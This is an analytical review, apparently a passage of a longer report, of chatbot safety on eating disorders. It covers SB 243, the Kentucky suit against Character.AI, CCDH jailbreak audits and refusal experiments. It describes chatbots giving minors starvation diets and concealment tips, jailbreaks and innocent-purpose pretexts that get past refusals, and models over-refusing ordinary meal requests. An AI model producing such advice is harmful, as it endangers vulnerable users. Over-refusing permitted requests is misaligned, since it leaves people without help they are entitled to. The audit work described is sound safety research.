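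California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express any of these to a crisis service. The law does not mention eating disorders. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

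These requirements cover a coach only if encouraging someone to starve counts as "self-harm content", a term the California Legislature did not define. Someone suing Character.AI could point out that the company's own rules treated eating disorders as self-harm. The company could answer that the rest of the law is about suicide, including the hotline referrals and the reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A court may well have to decide, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The protocol requirement applies to users of any age, unlike the British duties on eating disorder content, so if a court accepted the broad reading, the requirement would also cover adults with anorexia.

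Even then, the law might not produce a helpful reply. An operator could comply by adding a suicide hotline number to a coach bot's message, but someone who is proud of restricting food and doesn't feel suicidal has little reason to call it.

### Lawsuits and official action

In August 2025, 44 US state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies alleging, among other things, that their chatbots were normalising eating disorders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Texas had opened an investigation of Character.AI in December 2024, but Futurism's *Texas Attorney General Investigating Google-Backed AI Startup* describes it as based on laws about children's privacy and parental controls.

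Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI's developer and its two founders in January 2026, mainly under consumer protection law. He lists eating disorders among the subjects of inappropriate conversations with minors. He also cites a national press test in which a pro-anorexia coach advised a user who claimed to be 16, and the details match those of Futurism's test. Coleman describes that coach as one of many with tens of thousands of user interactions, but Futurism reported about 14,000 chats for it and did not estimate how many others were as popular.

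The company replied that it had gone further than the law requires by ending open-ended chat for minors, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Coleman is asking for $2,000 per count and an order against further deceptive practices.

The case may depend on who counts as the author of a chatbot's words. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The Kentucky attorney general argues that this protection does not apply, because the replies come from a model the company built and controls. Ofcom starts from nearly the opposite position, since the British Act covers user-made chatbots by treating their output as the users' content. Each view has some merit, because the creator of a coach writes the instruction to be cruel and the company's model generates the insults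 and diet plans.

Many of the examples in Coleman's first filing were blacked out. In October 2026 he filed an unredacted version. *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a wire report on NDTV, describes it. Kentucky alleges that in 2025 a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and told them to starve themselves. It isn't clear how the chats in the filing came about. If this one came from an ordinary user, it would be stronger evidence than a reporter's test in one respect, because nobody would have been trying to get the bot to say something shocking. The report doesn't describe the bot as an anorexia coach. If it was an ordinary character, deleting every coach on the platform would not have removed it.

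## Watchdog tests of mainstream assistants

Tests of coach bots on Character.AI reveal little about mainstream assistants, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, has tested several mainstream assistants directly. Its studies are adversarial audits, in which testers choose requests that a safe assistant should refuse and count how often the tested assistants comply. CCDH's headline figures are 41% for 2023 and 53% for 2025. Each figure pools results from different kinds of tests, so the counts from the individual tests are more useful.

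### Twenty prompts and three chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023) tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) and Snapchat's My AI with the same 20 prompts, based on eating disorder research and material from eating disorder forums. Most were direct requests for something dangerous, such as a severe diet, a drug to misuse or a way to hide uneaten food. Some used community slang, and one was a request for pro-anorexia sites. Two presented the request as hypothetical, a mild way of getting round a refusal.

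The researchers then repeated all 20 prompts with a jailbreak added.

| Chatbot | Harmful answers, plain prompts | Harmful answers, jailbroken prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 20 (8% to 42%) | 20 of 20 (84% to 100%) |
| Bard | 10 of 20 (30% to 70%) | 8 of 20 (22% to 61%) |
| My AI | 0 of 20 (0% to 16%) | 12 of 20 (39% to 78%) |
| All three | 14 of 60, or 23% (14% to 35%) | 40 of 60, or 67% (54% to 77%) |

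The counts are CCDH's. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from those counts with the Wilson method. They assume that the answers are independent, which isn't quite right for the bottom row, because all three chatbots answered the same 20 questions and a blatant request may well get a refusal from each of them.

My AI looked the safest of the three on plain prompts, refusing every one and encouraging the user to see a medical professional. With a jailbreak, it gave harmful answers to 12 of the 20 prompts, more than Bard did. A chatbot's refusal rate on plain prompts was evidently a poor predictor of how well it would resist a jailbreak. Bard's harmful answers fell from 10 without the jailbreak to 8 with it, which may only be chance, though an elaborate jailbreak could also have made some requests look more suspicious.

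CCDH explains that jailbreaks usually set up an intricate scenario in which the chatbot must take on traits that override its safety rules. A coach persona description works in much the same way. The jailbroken results may therefore better indicate how these assistants would have responded if a user had asked them to play a coach, although none of the prompts did so.

CCDH's own researchers decided which answers were harmful. Their report doesn't define "harmful" or specify how many people rated each answer, and CCDH had an interest in alarming results because it was arguing for regulation. It did publish all its prompts and a selection of the answers. Few readers would dispute that these answers are harmful, but the borderline cases are harder to check.

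The headline figure of 41% (73 of 180) combines the plain and jailbroken answers with 60 sets of pictures from image generators, 19 of which the researchers judged harmful. No chatbot user encounters that mixture, so the figure is not an estimate of anyone's risk.

### What members of one forum did with AI tools

CCDH also looked at an eating disorder forum with more than 500,000 users, where it found members using AI to make pictures and restrictive diet plans. One member posted a severely restrictive meal plan from ChatGPT. In a thread about AI-made thinspiration, members uploaded pictures, encouraged others to post their own and recommended the image generators Dall-E and Stable Diffusion. One shared the keywords they had used, and another looked forward to making personalised images once the tools got better at faces.

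These posts show that some members were already asking for the kind of thing CCDH tested, but not how many, since the 500,000 figure is the size of the whole forum. CCDH doesn't mention anyone there building a coach or swapping jailbreaks, and the member with the meal plan may not have needed a jailbreak. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to a fifth of the plain prompts in CCDH's test, and someone who gave an ordinary-sounding reason for dieting might not have been refused.

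### A simulated 13-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, tested only ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model. Researchers opened free accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one focused on self-harm and suicide, one on eating disorders, and one on alcohol and drugs. The eating disorder persona was unhappy with her appearance and becoming fixated on losing weight. The researchers had 20 prepared prompts for each persona and up to two hours to work through them. They also followed the chatbot's suggestions when they thought these might lead to harmful material.

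ChatGPT gave the eating disorder persona a dangerously restrictive diet within 20 minutes, advice on hiding her eating from her family within 25, and a list of appetite-suppressing drugs within 42. These times depend on the order of the researchers' questions, so they do not measure how long the safeguards lasted.

ChatGPT included cautions in all three answers but still gave the researchers what they had asked for. It warned that the diet was very aggressive and needed medical supervision. It began its advice on secrecy by suggesting that wanting to hide one's eating is often a sign of trouble, then listed ways to do it and offered more help.

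When ChatGPT did refuse, the researchers got around it without technical skill, by claiming an innocent purpose or saying they were asking for someone else. Once they had given such a reason, they rarely had to repeat it for the chatbot to keep answering. A model that uses the whole conversation to interpret each new message will tend to do this, and the trait is useful when the user is honest.

In one exchange, the researcher, posing as a 13-year-old, asked ChatGPT for a weight-loss text in the style of a social media post, then mostly accepted the chatbot's suggestions for how to continue. Within nine minutes of the account's creation, ChatGPT had offered a role-play character who boasted in her slogan that she didn't eat. The character glorified not eating, although she wasn't a coach.

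### What 1,200 answers are worth

A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so CCDH also sent each of the 60 prepared prompts to the model 20 times through the API. Researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. This method was more careful than the one described in 2023, though no one involved was independent of CCDH.

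Of the 400 answers about eating disorders, 264 (66%) were harmful. The shares were lower for suicide and self-harm (44%) and for drugs and alcohol (50%). Across all three topics, 638 of 1,200 answers (53%) were harmful.

The 95% confidence interval of 61% to 70% assumes that all 400 eating disorder answers are independent, but 20 answers to the same question are likely to resemble one another. CCDH reports that only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful answers through the API. Those 36 prompts produced all 638 harmful answers, an average of about 18 out of 20 each.

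Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per prompt (20) and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (identical). CCDH's counts imply a ρ of roughly 0.75 or more, so the divisor is at least 15. The 1,200 answers are then about as informative as 80 independent ones. If the same ρ applies to the eating disorder prompts, their 400 answers are equivalent to about 26 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 47% and 81%.

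Even the wider interval is valid only if the 20 prompts are a fair sample of some larger set of requests. CCDH picked them to probe for failures, and no formula can correct for that. A few were mild, such as a request for foods that relieve stress and another for ways to meet people who understand eating disorders. The model might have answered these safely every time, in which case it failed on nearly all the others. At least 14 of the 20 prompts must have produced at least one harmful answer, since 13 could account for at most 260 of the 264.

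The clustering also shows that refusals depended on wording. Someone who repeated a refused prompt word for word would usually have got another refusal, but rewording it or adding an innocent reason gave them a much better chance of an answer. People often reword their prompts without meaning to jailbreak anything.

*Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025), an Education Week article, reports in its headline that AI gave the researchers harmful advice "half the time". That figure comes from the API test, which didn't use the teenagers' accounts, so it can't show whether ChatGPT treated a registered 13-year-old more or less cautiously than an adult.

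CCDH argues that ChatGPT had not become safer on eating disorders since 2023, because 66% is higher than 41%. But the 41% also covers other chatbots, jailbreaks and pictures. ChatGPT's result for plain prompts in 2023 was 20%. Comparing 66% with that figure would suggest a steeper decline in safety, but the two studies used different prompts, and a fair comparison would give both versions the same ones.

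### Repeats on later models

For *The Illusion of AI Safety* (October 2025), CCDH put the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%), but gives no separate total for eating disorders. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave detailed tips on hiding an eating disorder, while GPT-4o refused.

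MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) describes GPT-5 as "significantly" worse, but the gap of 9 percentage points is not statistically significant. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-5 being about 3 points safer to 22 points less safe.

The models differed more clearly in how often they encouraged the user to continue after answering. GPT-5 did so in 99% of its responses, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

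In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) reran 30 CCDH prompts, ten of them about eating disorders, on three OpenAI models. They sent each prompt 100 times through the API, replied to each answer by claiming an innocent purpose, and had GPT-4o judge the answers before and after that claim. The table shows the share of harmful answers to the eating disorder prompts.

| Model | First answer | After the innocent reason |
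|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 52% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. Giving an innocent reason raised the share of harmful answers for two of the models but made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, which had already answered more than half the prompts harmfully. The 40-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reflects only four of ten prompts getting harmful answers instead of safe ones. Across all 30 prompts, 20% of GPT-5's first answers were harmful, compared with 53% in CCDH's own test. A different model version, settings or judge could explain the discrepancy.

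Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that did better in the same test, with 8.4% of its first answers on eating disorders being harmful. Ash may have done better partly because it answers less often. In another part of the study, it directly answered only about 5% of bland factual questions about suicide, such as which state has the highest rate, while the OpenAI models answered them all. CCDH's audits include no such harmless questions, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

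The same three OpenAI models gave safe answers every time on SimpleSafetyTests, an older set of plainly dangerous requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Stamatis and colleagues used a more lenient judge for that test, and it could count an answer as safe if the answer explained the risks. Even so, a model can pass every prompt on one list and fail half of those on another, so no single percentage describes how safe it is.

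Tests by other groups suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI and CCDH's prompts. With very little prompting, researchers at Northeastern University got eight popular chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, to give advice on suppressing appetite and avoiding food, even for a fictional minor. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenagers' accounts and found failures across several conditions, including eating disorders. It credited the companies with working on suicide prevention.

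That work may explain why chatbots so often do worse on eating disorders than on suicide, as they did in *Fake Friend* and as all three models did in the rerun. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that chatbots in role-plays from the company Mpathic generally handled explicit suicide risk better than eating disorders, where they missed subtler cues such as restriction presented as discipline or fitness. Mpathic's tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The testers may have written harder questions about eating disorders, but three separate sets of prompts produced the same pattern.

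### Out of date, or the wrong product?

OpenAI said the October 2025 study did not reflect improvements made earlier that month, including an updated GPT-5, Futurism reports. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October update meant to help ChatGPT recognise and support people in distress. The objection is partly fair, because an audit covers only the version tested. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both released after the update, each gave harmful first answers to more than half of the eating disorder prompts in the rerun.

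The available comparisons don't suggest that API tests like the rerun exaggerate the danger, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT has extra safeguards. In *Fake Friend*, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer in the app and only 36 through the API, even though the researchers tried each prompt 20 times through the API. CCDH suspects that hidden instructions in the app made the model more compliant. The gap could also come from the pretexts and longer conversations, which the researchers used only in the app.

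The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also tested GPT-5 in the app for *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. In September 2025, its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held one conversation about eating disorders and one about suicide. Sometimes using a pretext, they obtained a multi-day version of a severely restrictive diet, which the chatbot labelled unsafe and for illustration only. It then offered a milder weight-loss plan. The researchers reported the 20 worst answers through OpenAI's form and received one reply in two weeks. The test came before the October update, so it can't show whether the update worked.

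The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) compared apps with APIs across several companies, though it covered harms named in Canadian legislation and did not focus on eating disorders. Harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer one. The accompanying policy memo (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes putting one request to four consumer chatbots. The results differed too much to generalize from one assistant to the others: Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation and ChatGPT fell in between.

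### Were the prompts realistic?

CCDH based its prompts on eating disorder forums, where it observed at least one member getting a similar diet plan from ChatGPT. Graphika later found another such case. Someone deep in a pro-anorexia community could plausibly make these requests, but one person is less likely to make 20 of them in a row, and many people with anorexia would probably ask for something milder.

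CCDH's lists of blatant prompts could overstate how often ordinary users get harmful answers, but they could also understate how often an assistant fails to recognise an at-risk user who gives few clues. A request that names a disorder or an obviously dangerous goal is easier to recognise than a question about light dinners from someone who is starving. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using 97 questions that people had posted on a forum.

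The API test also gave the model no conversation history, so some of the answers that CCDH labelled harmful may have been reasonable replies to an unknown adult. A list of appetite-suppressing drugs, with their side effects and a note that they need a prescription, is close to what an adult might read in a pharmacy leaflet. It is a much worse answer for a 13-year-old who has spent 40 minutes asking how to eat less and hide it.

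### Does a warning make the answer acceptable?

In 2023, CCDH found that 94% of the chatbots' harmful answers (about 51 of 54) warned the user of danger and recommended professional help. Arguably, such answers treat the user as an adult, and the warnings might deter someone who had not realised how risky a diet was.

The warning is likely to help someone with anorexia much less, because she may already know the dangers but not believe they apply to her. She can also skip the warning and follow the plan. In a community that treats refusing food as proof of discipline, labeling a diet extreme could even make it more appealing. Wang and colleagues adopted the rule that a disclaimer does not excuse harmful advice, which seems right for detailed diets and tips on concealment.

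The rule is harder to apply when the answer is mainly a warning. A reply that names dangerous ways of losing weight to explain what they do to the body might belong in a school health lesson. CCDH's 2025 definition covers any information that could enable an eating disorder, which may put that reply in the same category as a personal starvation plan. A scale with several levels of harm would separate them. The companies can't easily defend the starvation plan, since OpenAI and Snapchat already had policies against promoting eating disorders in 2023.

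### What an adversarial audit can establish

The failures CCDH found in its audits recurred, took little skill to produce, and appeared again when other researchers used its prompts on newer models. A developer could not reasonably dismiss them as flukes, and even one harmful answer is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

Watchdog tests can't show how often real users get harmful answers, because they measure how often an assistant fails on a given request, not how many people make that request. If an assistant complies with two-thirds of requests for a starvation diet, a thousand times more people will be affected if one user in a thousand asks than if one in a million does. For someone who does ask, though, the failure rate is what matters, however low the average across all users.

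Stamatis and colleagues looked for the missing number in real conversations, sampling 20,000 from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. An automated judge and Ash's own safety system screened the conversations, and clinicians read those on which the two disagreed. The clinicians found three in which a user at risk of self-harm got no crisis resources, and no such cases involving suicide risk. The researchers call this a lower bound because clinicians read only a few hundred of the conversations.

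The audit checked whether crisis resources appeared, while the CCDH prompts tested for harmful advice, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The audit also covered only suicide and self-harm, among people who had chosen a therapy app. A similar study of eating disorders in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude would need the developers' cooperation, because they hold the conversations. It would also need a way to recognise users who have an eating disorder but never mention it, which the assistants themselves seem to do worst.

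## Controlled experiments on what makes models refuse

CCDH's audits used requests that a safe assistant should refuse, so they reveal little about what in a prompt makes a model refuse. In 2026 two research teams studied this by repeating the same questions while changing what the user revealed about herself. Both found that open-weight models responded much more cautiously when a prompt mentioned an eating disorder, so a user who doesn't mention her illness gets far less protection.

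### Candid and silent users

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) used templates to build 11,712 prompts, each combining a short statement about the user (the context) with a request. In neutral contexts, the user wants to eat well or lose weight. In risky contexts, she says she has an eating disorder, claims a professional's authority, or asks on behalf of a friend with a disorder. Neutral requests were for ordinary meal suggestions or permission to eat a particular food. Risky requests were for a severely restrictive meal plan or permission to eat something that isn't food, a behavior that can accompany severe restriction.

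The researchers gave every prompt to Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in versions small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. The models received no instructions about how to behave and no earlier conversation. A program sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals (which open with a refusal or a warning but still give the advice) and answers. The table shows the share of full refusals.

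| Context | Request | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| Risky | Neutral | 94% | 46% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 83% | 97% | 70% |

Gemma fully refused 94% of ordinary requests in risky contexts, such as when a user says she has anorexia and asks for a day's meal plan or whether she can eat her mother's cake. It fully refused only 2% of another group of requests, such as when a user mentions no illness, says she wants to eat healthily, and asks for a plan that would leave her badly underfed.

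The 2% figure is a poor guide to how Gemma handles requests for restrictive diets. It represents 5 refusals in 264 prompts, and 240 of those prompts were about eating things that aren't food. If Gemma correctly told the user not to eat them, the program counted the reply as an answer, not a refusal. Only the other 24 prompts asked for a restrictive plan, and Gemma refused at most five of them (21%). When the same request came with a risky context, it refused at least 90% of the time, by the paper's counts. Gemma therefore still treated the two users differently, but the gap is smaller than 94% against 2%.

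The odd drop in Gemma's refusals, from 94% to 83% when both context and request were risky, probably has the same cause. Most of those requests were also not about food, and a plain "no" again didn't count as a refusal.

A refusal may do the candid user some good. About four-fifths of the ordinary requests in risky contexts asked whether the user could eat a particular food. The clinicians who advised Pucci's team saw these questions as reassurance-seeking, which can keep a disorder going, so answering each one directly may not help. But Gemma also refused nearly all requests for meal suggestions in risky contexts, and some people who mention anorexia when they ask for a meal plan are presumably trying to eat more.

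Users who don't mention their disorder are the greater worry. Someone who has mentioned hers and been refused can open a new chat and leave it out, which would probably be enough to get the plan from Gemma. A safeguard that depends on disclosure is weakest for people with ego-syntonic disorders. The clinicians told the researchers that these people may avoid care and turn to AI for support that doesn't challenge their beliefs, and may even craft prompts to manipulate the model.

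Like Gemma, Llama refused none or almost none of the requests for restrictive plans in neutral contexts. All 24 of its replies named typical diet foods and cooking methods. Qwen was the most compliant, answering 96% of requests for meal suggestions even though nearly all of them came with a risky context. When the user had mentioned a disorder and wanted a severely restrictive plan, Qwen's replies nearly always named foods to eat. Nearly all of its refusals were to questions about whether the user could eat something.

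### Sensitivity to particular words

Llama fully refused 73% of prompts that used the term "anorexia" and 82% of those that used "anorexia nervosa", though the two terms usually mean the same illness. A model that understood the danger of an eating disorder would presumably treat them alike. Llama refused only 41% of prompts that mentioned binge eating disorder. Pucci and colleagues suggest that models give weaker protection for disorders that appear less often in their training data. That might explain the result for binge eating disorder, but it can't easily explain why Llama refused more often when prompts included the word "nervosa".

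Some of the difference between disorders may be reasonable. An ordinary meal suggestion could be less dangerous for someone who binges than for someone who is starving. But many people with binge eating disorder diet between binges, and a severely restrictive plan could make the next binge more likely.

The researchers also conclude that models, particularly Qwen, comply more when the user says she is a specialist or that a professional has told her to ask. Qwen answered 94% of these prompts, compared with 48% of prompts with no such claim or mention of a friend. However, the two groups contained different kinds of request, which may explain the gap. Every prompt with a claim of authority asked for meal suggestions, which Qwen nearly always gave, while most of the others asked for permission to eat something.

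A fairer comparison uses only requests for meal suggestions from users who state a disorder. Without a claim of authority, Qwen answered about 98% of these, so the claim, if anything, made it slightly less compliant. Llama answered roughly 24% without the claim and 28% with it. Gemma fully refused about 97% or more either way. These figures come from the paper's published counts, and they give little evidence that a claim of authority made these models more likely to answer. It may still have changed how much detail they gave. Qwen's replies to supposed doctors included many quantities and cooking methods, but one would expect those in any meal plan.

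Asking for a friend worked no better, as Gemma refused all 72 of those prompts and Llama refused 90%. In CCDH's *Fake Friend* tests, by contrast, researchers often got round ChatGPT's refusals by saying they were asking for someone else. Each of Pucci's friend prompts named the friend's disorder, which may have cancelled any benefit of the pretext. The two studies also used different models, and CCDH's researchers could keep talking after a refusal.

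### Warnings followed by the diet

About 85 of the 35,136 replies in Pucci's full set (0.24%) were partial refusals. More than half of these were Gemma's replies to prompts that didn't mention a disorder.

That figure probably understates how often a model warns the user and then helps, because the program could count a reply as a plain answer even if it contained cautions or advice to see a professional. In one reply the researchers reproduce, the model tells a user with anorexia that it is sorry she is struggling and recommends a specialist, then offers a general plan anyway and lists the day's meals.

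Most of the harmful answers in CCDH's 2023 audit also came with a warning. That finding differs from Pucci's 0.24% partly because CCDH looked for warnings in answers it had already judged harmful, while Pucci's program counted a narrower pattern among all replies. A developer who measured only the narrower pattern could easily conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

### What the clinician thought of the replies

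An eating disorder specialist who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. She judged all 60 full refusals safe. Of the 208 replies that gave at least some advice, she judged 93 (44.7%) safe and 115 unsafe. The paper gives 44.7% as the safe share of all the replies she rated, but the correct figure based on its counts is 57%.

No refusal was rated unsafe, which follows almost automatically from the definition. A reply was unsafe if its guidance about food could sustain disordered eating, and a reply that withholds guidance can hardly do that. The rating didn't cover whether the user felt rejected, tried another chatbot or sought treatment. The clinicians the team consulted warned that pointing people to official resources may not be enough, especially for isolated users who want validation. So the result supports refusal over the advice these models gave, but doesn't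 show whether another kind of reply would have been better.

When the context was neutral, with no mention of a disorder, but the request was risky, the clinician judged 15 of 21 replies from each of the three models unsafe. The identical totals suggest that her judgement depended mostly on the request. When the context was risky but the request was ordinary, she judged 21 of Qwen's 23 replies unsafe, 10 of Llama's 23 and none of Gemma's, which were all refusals.

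Her standard was strict. She marked 7 of 23 replies from each model, Gemma and Llama, as unsafe even when neither part of the prompt was risky. In her comments on these replies, she objected to dividing foods into healthy and less healthy, discussing portion control and recommending the same few "clean" foods. Many dietitians' leaflets do the same. Her objection makes sense for a reader with anorexia, but applying it to every user would mean changing how assistants talk about food in general.

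The researchers tried to measure this kind of language across all the replies by counting words that they thought might feed "food noise", a term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. The count is a weak measure of harm. The word lists include "fresh", "whole" and "broccoli", so almost any helpful answer about dinner will match, and refusals can match too. When a restrictive request came with a risky context, 94% of Gemma's replies contained a word from the restriction list, although Gemma had refused at least nine in ten of those requests.

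The results are more informative when the researchers leave out full refusals. About 9% of the words in Llama's answers were on the lists when both context and request were neutral, and about 10% when both were risky. Llama refused risky prompts far more often, but when it answered them, it seems to have written about food in much the same way as it did for neutral prompts.

The refusal counts are also open to some doubt. The sorting program matched human labels on 267 of the 268 rated replies, but the researchers appear to have written its rules using those same replies, so it may be less accurate on the rest. Human raters also found no refusals among the sample's 45 Qwen replies in risky contexts, while the program's rates for the full set were 46% and 70%. That gap is too large to be chance alone, but the sample may have contained a higher share of requests for meal plans, which Qwen almost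 never refused.

### Real questions with invented profiles

A template makes it easy to change one detail at a time, but few people write to a chatbot in such bare sentences. Wang and colleagues instead started from their 97 forum questions (the abstract rounds this to 100). The paper describes the forum as both pro-anorexia and supportive, so the questions may come from people at different stages of illness and recovery, and the results don't apply only to people who want to stay ill. In a typical question, which the researchers paraphrased, someone close to her target weight uses community slang to ask how to lose a lot more within a month.

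The researchers sent each question to Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, which are newer and larger than Pucci's models. They sent it once on its own and 16 times with a profile of the user, which was different each time. Another language model wrote the profiles in the style of pro-anorexia accounts on X, with details such as a pet or a favourite game. A script then added two of three characteristics: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and body mass index (low or high). About 70% of the profiles also explicitly mentioned an eating disorder, such as by saying that the user was relapsing. Each model therefore received 97 × 17 = 1,649 prompts.

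A separate model, Claude, acted as the judge. It graded every reply for seven kinds of harm that another team had defined with clinicians, including generic diet advice and help with hiding symptoms. A low-risk grade earned two points, medium risk one and high risk none. The safety score is the total divided by the highest possible total:

Safety score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) / (7 × 2)

A reply can score 79% and still be one that someone with anorexia should never get. For example, a reply that gives the user a personal diet target is high risk for generic advice (0 points). If it also ignores signs that she is already restricting, it is medium risk for encouraging disordered behaviour (1 point). If it is low risk in the other five categories, it earns 10 more points, for a total of 11/14, or 79%. Gemma's average with profiles was almost the same, at 79.5%.

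With profiles, GLM averaged 82.8% and Qwen 67.7%. GLM has about 25 times as many parameters as Gemma, so size alone evidently did little to improve safety. Without profiles, all three models scored six to eight points lower, and high-risk grades were about twice as common. The questions already contained slang and other signs of illness, but the models often failed to act on them.

### How much a stated disorder helps

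The models scored 10 to 14 points higher when a profile explicitly mentioned an eating disorder than when they were given the question alone. One step in one category, such as from high to medium risk, is worth about seven points, so the average gain was between one and two steps in total across the seven categories. This improvement is modest compared with Gemma 2's change from rarely refusing restrictive plans to nearly always refusing them.

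The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the disclosure, because the question on its own also lacked the rest of the profile. A cleaner test would compare two profiles that differ only in the disclosure. Still, the disclosure seems to account for most of the increase in scores. If 70% of profiles raised scores by at least 10 points and the average gain across all profiles was at most eight, the remaining profiles can't have raised scores by more than about three points on average.

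The gain could be larger than it looks, because scores rose despite a stricter standard for users who had shown signs of disordered eating. Wang and colleagues told the judge to treat generic diet figures as high risk for these users and as medium risk for others. A model that gave the same reply to both groups would therefore have scored worse with the first.

The exception was the category for narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders, such as the belief that only thin people get them. Scores there fell when the profile mentioned a disorder. The models apparently gave less harmful advice but still didn't correct mistaken beliefs in the question. This matters for members of these communities who compare themselves with thinner people and decide they aren't ill enough for help. The result is less certain than the others because the judge agreed with a human expert least often in this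 category.

### Body size, gender and race

Scores differed most by the user's apparent body size, more than by whether the user stated a disorder. Given the same question, Gemma and GLM gave replies that scored about 15 points higher for profiles with a low BMI than for those with a high BMI. For Qwen, the difference was about 25 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the models' extra caution towards low-BMI users to the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women. But each profile gave both a current BMI and a lower goal, so changing the BMI also changed what the goal implied. The low-BMI user was already dangerously thin and wanted to lose more, which is itself a strong sign of anorexia, while the high-BMI user's goal could pass for ordinary weight loss. Some extra caution towards the low-BMI user is good clinical judgement, and the experiment can't separate it from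 prejudice about size.

The second user still needed more protection than she got. Her question came from an eating disorder forum, and her profile imitated a pro-anorexia account and usually mentioned a disorder. Someone can restrict food severely and become medically ill without being thin. People around her may praise the weight loss, and if a chatbot does too, she loses another chance to have her illness noticed.

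The gender and race gaps were generally under five points, less than one step in one category. Replies to women scored higher than replies to men, and replies to White users scored higher than replies to Black or Asian users. Scores for Black and Asian users did not differ significantly. The gaps were statistically reliable because the researchers compared replies to the same questions, but they were too small to matter much in any one chat. They may matter more across millions of chats, or for men who already find it hard to get a diagnosis.

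Pucci's study found no such consistent pattern. Llama fully refused 67% of prompts from men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people, although the stereotype would predict more refusals for women than for men. Gemma's and Qwen's refusal rates differed by no more than about three points between genders. Both results can be right, because refusal rates and safety scores measure different things, but "models protect women more" is too general a conclusion.

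According to Wang's paper, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a patient's demographic details altered language models' diagnoses of anorexia even when the symptoms stayed the same. A wrong diagnosis and an unsafe reply are separate failures, but a model that doesn't recognise an illness in certain kinds of people may also reply to them less carefully.

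### A lenient judge

To check the judge, a clinical expert graded all three models' replies to 30 of the questions. Her grades matched the judge's in 74% of cases. The judge rated the risk lower than she did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%. On questions seeking help with hiding symptoms, it understated the risk in 25% of cases. The models scored best in that category, possibly in part because the judge underrated the risk.

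If the judge is equally lenient towards every kind of user, the safety scores are too high but the gaps between users are about right. Nobody has confirmed that the judge is equally lenient. The expert graded only replies to questions without profiles, while the judge read the profiles before grading. If the judge, Claude, shares the stereotypes the study tested for, it may have graded replies to some users more strictly than others, which could have widened or narrowed the gaps.

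The expert also did not see the original questions, although the grading rules depend on what the user has revealed. Some disagreements may therefore have arisen because she lacked information. Having several clinicians grade the full exchanges, including the profiles, would give a much firmer answer.

### Why one study found refusals everywhere and the other almost none

Across all of Pucci's prompts, the models fully refused 64% of the time. In Wang's study, the refusal rate was 0.04%, or about two of 4,947 replies. The studies differ in at least three ways, so the two rates alone don't show that models had almost stopped refusing.

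The two studies define refusal differently. Pucci counts any reply that withholds the requested advice as a full refusal, even if it is warm and detailed. One such reply, to a user with anorexia, contains sympathy, reassurance that recovery is possible and a list of places to get help. Wang and colleagues count only flat refusals, with no engagement. They would probably class that reply as a tailored decline, which withholds the harmful part but responds to the person, and grade it low risk. Their paper doesn't report how many low-risk replies were tailored declines, so the share of users who didn't get what they asked for is unknown.

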